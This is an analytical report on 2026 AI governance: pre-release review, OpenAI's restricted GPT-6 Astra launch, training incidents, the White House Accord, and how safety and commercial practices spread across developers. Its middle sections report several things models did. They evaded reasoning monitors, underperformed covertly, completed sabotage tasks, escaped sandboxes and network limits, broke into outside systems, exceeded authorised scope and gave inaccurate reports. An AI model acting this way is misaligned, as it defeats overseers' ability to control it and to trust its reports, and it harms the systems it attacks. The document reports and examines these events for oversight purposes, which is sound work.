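The security argument for early review is that if defenders get a powerful hacking model a few weeks before attackers do, they can patch hospitals, banks and power networks first. The government can help because it knows about threats that companies cannot see. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

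Review before release will still miss problems, because testers cannot try everything that millions of users will. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the government reacted to Amazon's findings only after the model was public. Testers who have thirty days with a covered model might catch more.

OpenAI objected to the way the government handled access to GPT-5.6, arguing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders it is supposed to help. The preview lasted less than two weeks, so the harm was small this time. It would be greater if officials had to consider customers one by one for every release, and a company they left out could fall behind a competitor they approved.

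On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory tests of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI also chooses which firms to admit to Daybreak, but those it rejects can try Anthropic or Google, whereas rejection by the government may leave a firm with no alternative.

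The executive order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a regional power grid, for example, could then check whether it qualified and challenge a refusal that did not follow the criteria.

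The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models first and government agencies to make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers.

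They do depend on government money, often from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could therefore resist pressure from a developer more easily than pressure from the officials whose judgement they were checking. Their assessments would also take time, and the Federation's plan would keep the tests classified, so an outsider still could not check why a model had been covered.

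## September to December 2026: restricted launches, a cancelled release and internal use

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days at the government's request. Its own safety policy soon caused longer delays. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its next model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

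### GPT-6 Astra

The Critical level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems unaided, and models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for Astra's rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file.

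OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. For Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, delayed larger training runs for future versions until 28 August, and trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

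OpenAI gave some cybersecurity customers access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan did not get access. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes OpenAI's plan to add the other paid plans and the API "over the coming days". OpenAI had spread GPT-2's release over nine months to study each stage. A rollout over a few days may reveal technical faults but is too short to show much about misuse.

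The more lasting restriction was on advanced security work. The public version refuses tasks such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. OpenAI let a small group of testers use the model for such work and planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue customers.

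OpenAI also added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API ends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the monitor can interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive for a customer running a long task through the API than for someone using ChatGPT.

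### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements in how well the model respects limits. In one test, each model met a barrier, such as an access error, partway through an office task. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, OpenAI hid a second, easier target in the software surrounding some very hard hacking tasks. Sol attacked that target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

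The UK's AI Security Institute got less favourable results than the developer in late September. It found that Astra departed from its intended behaviour more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and launched cyberattacks on its own in simulations at much higher rates, according to Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*. The results could differ because the test situations did, which is a good reason not to rely on the developer's tests alone.

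Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests with such instructions, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. But OpenAI also wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

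This weakens some of the encouraging results in the same card. OpenAI simulated Astra's use by its own programmers and, by reading the chain of thought, counted about 53% fewer serious signs of misalignment than with Sol. A model that wrote down less of its incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags even if its behaviour had not improved. The tests that counted actions, such as attacks on the hidden target, don't have this problem.

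Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model's own good behaviour was the main protection and that monitoring was an additional one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

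OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but internal tests showed that it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough or describe its work to users accurately enough.

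These faults make each other worse. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, unless the obstacle is a rule. If the agent breaks the rule and then gives the user an inaccurate report, the user may never find out.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol through the API and to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education customers, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). By then Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on an independent index at a lower introductory price. This competition made holding back GPT-6.1 commercially costly and gave OpenAI a strong reason not to wait much longer.

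In the intervening seven weeks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI also narrowed access to the new model, planning at launch to relax GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity refusals only for customers approved for Daybreak Red.

The evidence that the model itself had improved is mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, in which both new models perform about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but are more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The comparisons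 are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The tests included diagnosing failed research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI warns that a model could, for example, alter evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which would compromise safety work on later models. This could happen inside OpenAI even if no customer had access to the model.

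### Incidents before any release

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model to the public, but the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while models were being trained or tested. In July, OpenAI paused its staff's use of an experimental model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* recounts one case in which it found a way to post on public GitHub pages, although OpenAI had told it to use only the messaging service Slack. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and resumed limited use.

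The main model in that month's attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Стандарт. A duty to publish a card at launch would therefore not have covered it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped its network restrictions during training.

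Some existing reports cover part of this gap. Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss internal models that add significant risk, and California receives summaries, which the public cannot obtain, of the risk from internal use. The GPT-6 Astra card's section on internal deployment is only three paragraphs long. It describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all work with tools, and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The section gives no dates for internal use, and OpenAI published it only when the model went on sale.

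People affected by an incident may also have to wait for information. In September, OpenAI apologised for how it handled a case in which its agents had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even regular public reports would be too slow for a victim who needs to secure a system immediately.

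### Safety cases and stop controls

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research models train in sandboxes without access to the live internet. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can connect it to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. ITHome (2026) reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring at this stage, because the extra access raises the risks.

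OpenAI is also introducing safety cases for training, whereas Google DeepMind's policy requires them before release. OpenAI wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout a training run, and the people who want to continue a run will have to provide it. OpenAI accepts that this may slow releases. The evidence may be unreliable, however, because OpenAI has found that its newer models are better at recognising tests and evading monitors.

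For monitoring, OpenAI first looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole record and decide whether to alert a person. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives two results:

- OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack. The new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face.
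- In the incident of 20 September, the model used a fault in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses, to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

The September incident is the better evidence, because OpenAI had designed the new system with the Hugging Face attack in mind. It also shows that people still need time to notice and understand a problem. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, but someone or something must first decide to give it.

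### The White House Accord

Outside checks on training may come from an agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence as voluntary. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. They promised four kinds of control:

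- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed dates, as Reuters reported:

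| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls in place, and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The Accord covers training directly, unlike a law that applies only once a model is released. But its signatories may hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to check against. The signatories also write those standards together, and the auditors report to the board. The four controls don't include a promise to publish the auditors' findings.

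### Models that may never be released

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions, reported that the next OpenAI and Anthropic models outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. The models are also harder to control in internal tests, according to the report, and some may never be released to the public. According to Exame's summary of the report (2026), staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for the whole next generation.

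Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It also gives the developer time to fix a fault like GPT-6.1's before millions of people depend on the model. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risks, and the summer's incidents support this. An employee's agent may have access to code and infrastructure that no customer could reach, and someone could still try to steal the weights.

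When outsiders can't test a model, they also lose the chance to correct the developer's judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own biology tests for the High level and slightly better overall on its tests for the Critical level, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements.

Some results can be checked without access to the model that produced them. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had produced it with a research version of Claude, and the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. Checking whether the same model obeys its restrictions would require access to it or to reliable records of its behaviour.

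OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level. InfoCom (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

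Withholding a model that exceeds its permissions is still safer for the public, because release would add misuse by outsiders to the risks inside the company. Without selling access, the developer could let independent evaluators test the model on secure premises and publish their conclusions. That would preserve most of the protection and give the public an assessment other than the company's own.

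## How the practices spread between developers

OpenAI was early with most of these practices. Its competitors adopted some within months and others only after years. In this table, "by" means a practice was in place at that date and may have started earlier. A dash means the date is unknown, not that the developer lacked the practice.

| Developer | Paid API | Named model tiers | Safety card with dangerous-capability tests | Trusted access |
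|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2020 | 2020: Ada, Babbage, Curie, Davinci | March 2023: GPT-4 | February 2026: Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Anthropic | By March 2024 | By March 2024: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | By May 2025: Claude Opus 4 | By May 2025: exemptions from biological filters |
| Google | – | By December 2023: Ultra, Pro, Nano | By April 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro | By July 2026: Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |
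| Meta | July 2026: Muse Spark 1.1 | By October 2026: Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | By April 2026: Muse Spark | None found |
| xAI | – | – | By 2026: Grok 4.20 | – |

Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are left out because their first dates are uncertain. Trusted access for cybersecurity spread quickly. Anthropic adopted it two months after OpenAI, and Google three months later. Meta started charging for an API almost six years after OpenAI did, because it had given its models away until then.

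### Meta starts to sell its models

Llama 4, one of Meta's open-weight models, damaged the company's reputation because Meta had raised its benchmark scores with specialised versions that it never released (Fortune, 2026). On 8 April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Meta offered it through the Meta AI app and website, and gave a few selected users a private preview of an API (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026).

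The public API followed in July, and according to Quartz (2026) it was the first time Meta had charged businesses for a model. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Summarizing a 20,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens would cost about 3.4 cents at Meta's price. By November the same job cost 6 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol and 24 cents on Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models, so the discount depends on which models count as comparable.

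Meta also made it easy to switch to its API. In *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, de Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) explain that the service accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. A customer with software written for OpenAI only has to change the web address, the key and the model name.

In August, Meta went back to publishing weights as well. It released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes the change to the rising cost of running AI models and to businesses wanting more control over them.

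On 12 October Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as hosted services. It limits the Full version to subscribers of its coding product (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. The model's licence has commercial limits that Glimmer's does not. Meta now sells access to its best models and releases the weights of weaker ones, a change from its early Llama releases, which left it with no model to sell.

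### What Meta copied from its competitors' cards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the model's launch, though the launch post had already summarised the results. The report resembles OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. It covers thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, then tests of jailbreaks and of the model's behaviour.

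Meta took some of its comparison scores from competitors' cards. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4%. Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, but on only 37 of the challenges. If Opus had failed the other three, it would still have scored about 86%, so the missing challenges don't change the ranking.

The document includes unfavourable results. Attackers who adapted their approach over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

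Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out an attack. To bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", Meta relied on refusals, on detecting persistent misuse and on monitoring suspicious users over time, though a downloaded copy of the model would keep only the refusals.

*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported that Meta had given the model additional safety training and that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. A full report is more useful before an open release than before a hosted one, because Meta can't recall the weights if a reader finds a serious mistake in the company's reasoning.

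### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI adopted safety cards late and has not used them consistently. After launching Grok 4 without a card, it assessed risks in its card for Grok 4.20 but wrote mainly about capabilities in the one for Grok 4.5. A date in the table therefore doesn't mean that a developer has kept up the practice.

Chinese developers have made publishing weights a normal way to release a strong model. PYMNTS reported that Baidu did so with a lower-cost model in November 2026. Chinese developers' technical reports can also be more informative than American ones about how a model works. For example, DeepSeek's V3 report gives the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computing time, all of which OpenAI left out for GPT-4.

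Those figures are useful for running or improving the model, but they don't show whether it could help someone make a weapon. A developer can describe a model's training in great detail without having tested it for dangerous capabilities, so readers have to check each 2026 release for those tests.

Some of the evidence about Chinese models comes from their competitors. Meta tested how well several models could manipulate people, a skill attackers use to obtain passwords. Its own Muse Spark scored 57.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 54.0, Alibaba's Qwen3 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 41.2. Meta compared Muse Spark with open models because other companies' hosted models refused too many of the requests. Anthropic tested a Kimi model because it wanted to show that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. Both companies chose tests for their own purposes, so the results don't replace a full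 assessment of the Chinese models.

### Google's restricted cybersecurity models

On 21 July 2026 Google announced a model for finding and fixing software flaws, which it planned to give only to governments and trusted partners. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) explains that these users would reach the model through CodeMender, Google's agent for securing code. CodeMender calls the model several times, checks the findings and combines them into one report.

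Google announced the next version on 2 September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, and opened applications to the Fairwind Program, a vetting scheme that gives priority to government authorities, critical infrastructure operators and software maintainers. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to the public with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks and gave approved defenders the Cyber model, which has looser safeguards. The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) notes that Google did not name the governments.

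Google's scheme has the same basic structure as Daybreak and Glasswing. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted versions of their largest models, while Google used its small, cheap Flash line and concentrated on repairing flaws. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a leading frontier model at a much higher cost.

There is good reason to vet the users of 3.5 Flash Cyber, because a model built for repairs can also be used for attacks. Google's researchers used it for two hours and found several serious flaws in the company's systems. The model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past standard defences.

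Google also had a practical reason to build such a model. When it compared models on unpublished flaws in Chrome, it left out competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because their safeguards blocked the work. Google's security staff could presumably have applied to a competitor for vetted access, but that competitor would then have controlled a tool they needed.

### Which explanations fit the dates

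These practices did not begin with pledges or laws. OpenAI was selling GPT-3 in four tiers 20 months before it signed the joint recommendations of 2022. It published the GPT-4 card four months before the White House commitments, and it launched Trusted Access for Cyber before the executive order that mentions trusted partners. No pledge or law has called for model names such as Haiku or Luna.

Joint pledges did more to spread safety policies than to spread system cards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety policies by the time of the Seoul summit, but the deadline companies agreed to there gave others a reason to finish theirs. The commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models.

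That deadline came with California's law in January 2026. In April, Meta updated its safety framework and introduced its Safety & Preparedness Reports. It also wrote one for Muse Spark 1.1, the model it sold through the API. The timing is consistent with legal pressure, but Meta was also starting to compete for business customers whose other suppliers already published such documents. The dates alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

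California's law may not cover every strong open model. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max, which uses 71 billion weights at a time, on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but well below California's, though any further training would add to the total.

A shared technical problem best explains trusted access in cybersecurity, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models that could help attackers as well as defenders. Meta also fits this explanation. In April it rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate or lower, and the model was well behind Opus 4.6 at hacking, so Meta had less to gain from vetting users. It could have more to gain if it develops a more capable Muse model.

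Imitation explains how developers carried out a practice better than why they adopted it. Meta had commercial reasons to sell an API, but it copied OpenAI's and Anthropic's request formats because customers had already written software for them. Some customers wanted a cheap hosted service and others wanted weights they could run themselves, which helps to explain why Meta offered both.

### Why selling spread further than safety reporting

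A developer that sells an API earns money from it immediately and can see which prices attract customers. Competitors can also see those prices and copy them without doing any research, and customers can easily compare them. In November 2026, Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive agent tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens, the same price as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

A safety report takes months of specialists' time and may reveal that a product is worse than its competitors. Much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the model, such as potential victims of an attack. Customers can't easily compare reports because each developer chooses its own tests. A company that publishes late saves time and usually loses few sales. OpenAI and Google gained users for their undocumented products in 2025 while critics were still asking for the system cards.

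Commercial practices such as paid access have spread further across the industry than safety reporting, but a company may adopt either first. Meta published its safety report on Muse Spark in April and opened the paid public API in July.

The short model card, which takes much less work to write than a long one, has spread widely. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

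Laufer and colleagues also traced how models descend from one another. Someone fine-tunes a published model and uploads the result, and others adapt that version. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Over successive generations, cards tended to become shorter and to contain more template or automatically generated text. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original model's terms.

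Modified versions of a model like Muse Spark Open may therefore come with less safety evidence than the original. Meta's results apply to the weights it published. Someone may fine-tune the model to refuse less and release it with a few lines of description and no new tests, and users can't assume that the original results still hold.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year, so restricted access gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. Suppose a developer gives a new hacking model to vetted defenders in April, and an equally capable open model appears in October. If vetting and training their staff takes two months, the defenders have four months left to find flaws, write patches and get users to install them. A second restricted programme that admits a hospital's suppliers in September would help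 that hospital very little, because the suppliers would have only about a month before the open model appeared.

The lag can also be much smaller in a particular field than it is on average. Meta tested models on the difficult steps in making biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 50.0, while an open model that Meta did not name scored 56.3. On the chemical test, the open model scored lower, at 53.3 against Muse Spark's 66.7. These results suggest that filters on Muse Spark kept less from a determined attacker in biology than an overall ranking would imply. They don't show that open models had caught up with the leaders, because Muse Spark was not the strongest hosted model in every field.

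Open models are also becoming easier to run. Meta says two Mac Studio computers with a combined terabyte of memory can run Muse Spark Open. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that using such models at scale can still take a lot of hardware and expertise. A criminal group might be able to run one copy but struggle to run hundreds of agents at once, so it may remain unable to carry out attacks that depend on scale for longer.

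Restricting access may lengthen the lag slightly, because developers who can't send requests to a model can't train their own models on its answers. They can still make the same advances through their own research.

Developers could review their restrictions whenever a strong open model appears. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, refusing to help an unvetted programmer find it offers little protection and leaves the programmer at a disadvantage. The developer could relax that restriction and keep restricting skills that open models still lack, such as building a chain of exploits against a well-defended system.

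The same approach is riskier in biology, where a few months are rarely enough to prepare a vaccine. If an open model can give dangerous help, refusals by hosted models don't protect anyone from a person who downloads the open one. Besides training the open model to refuse, its developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Meta says it filtered Muse Spark's data this way. Any protection from that filtering remains after someone downloads the weights, but Meta's monitoring of users does not.
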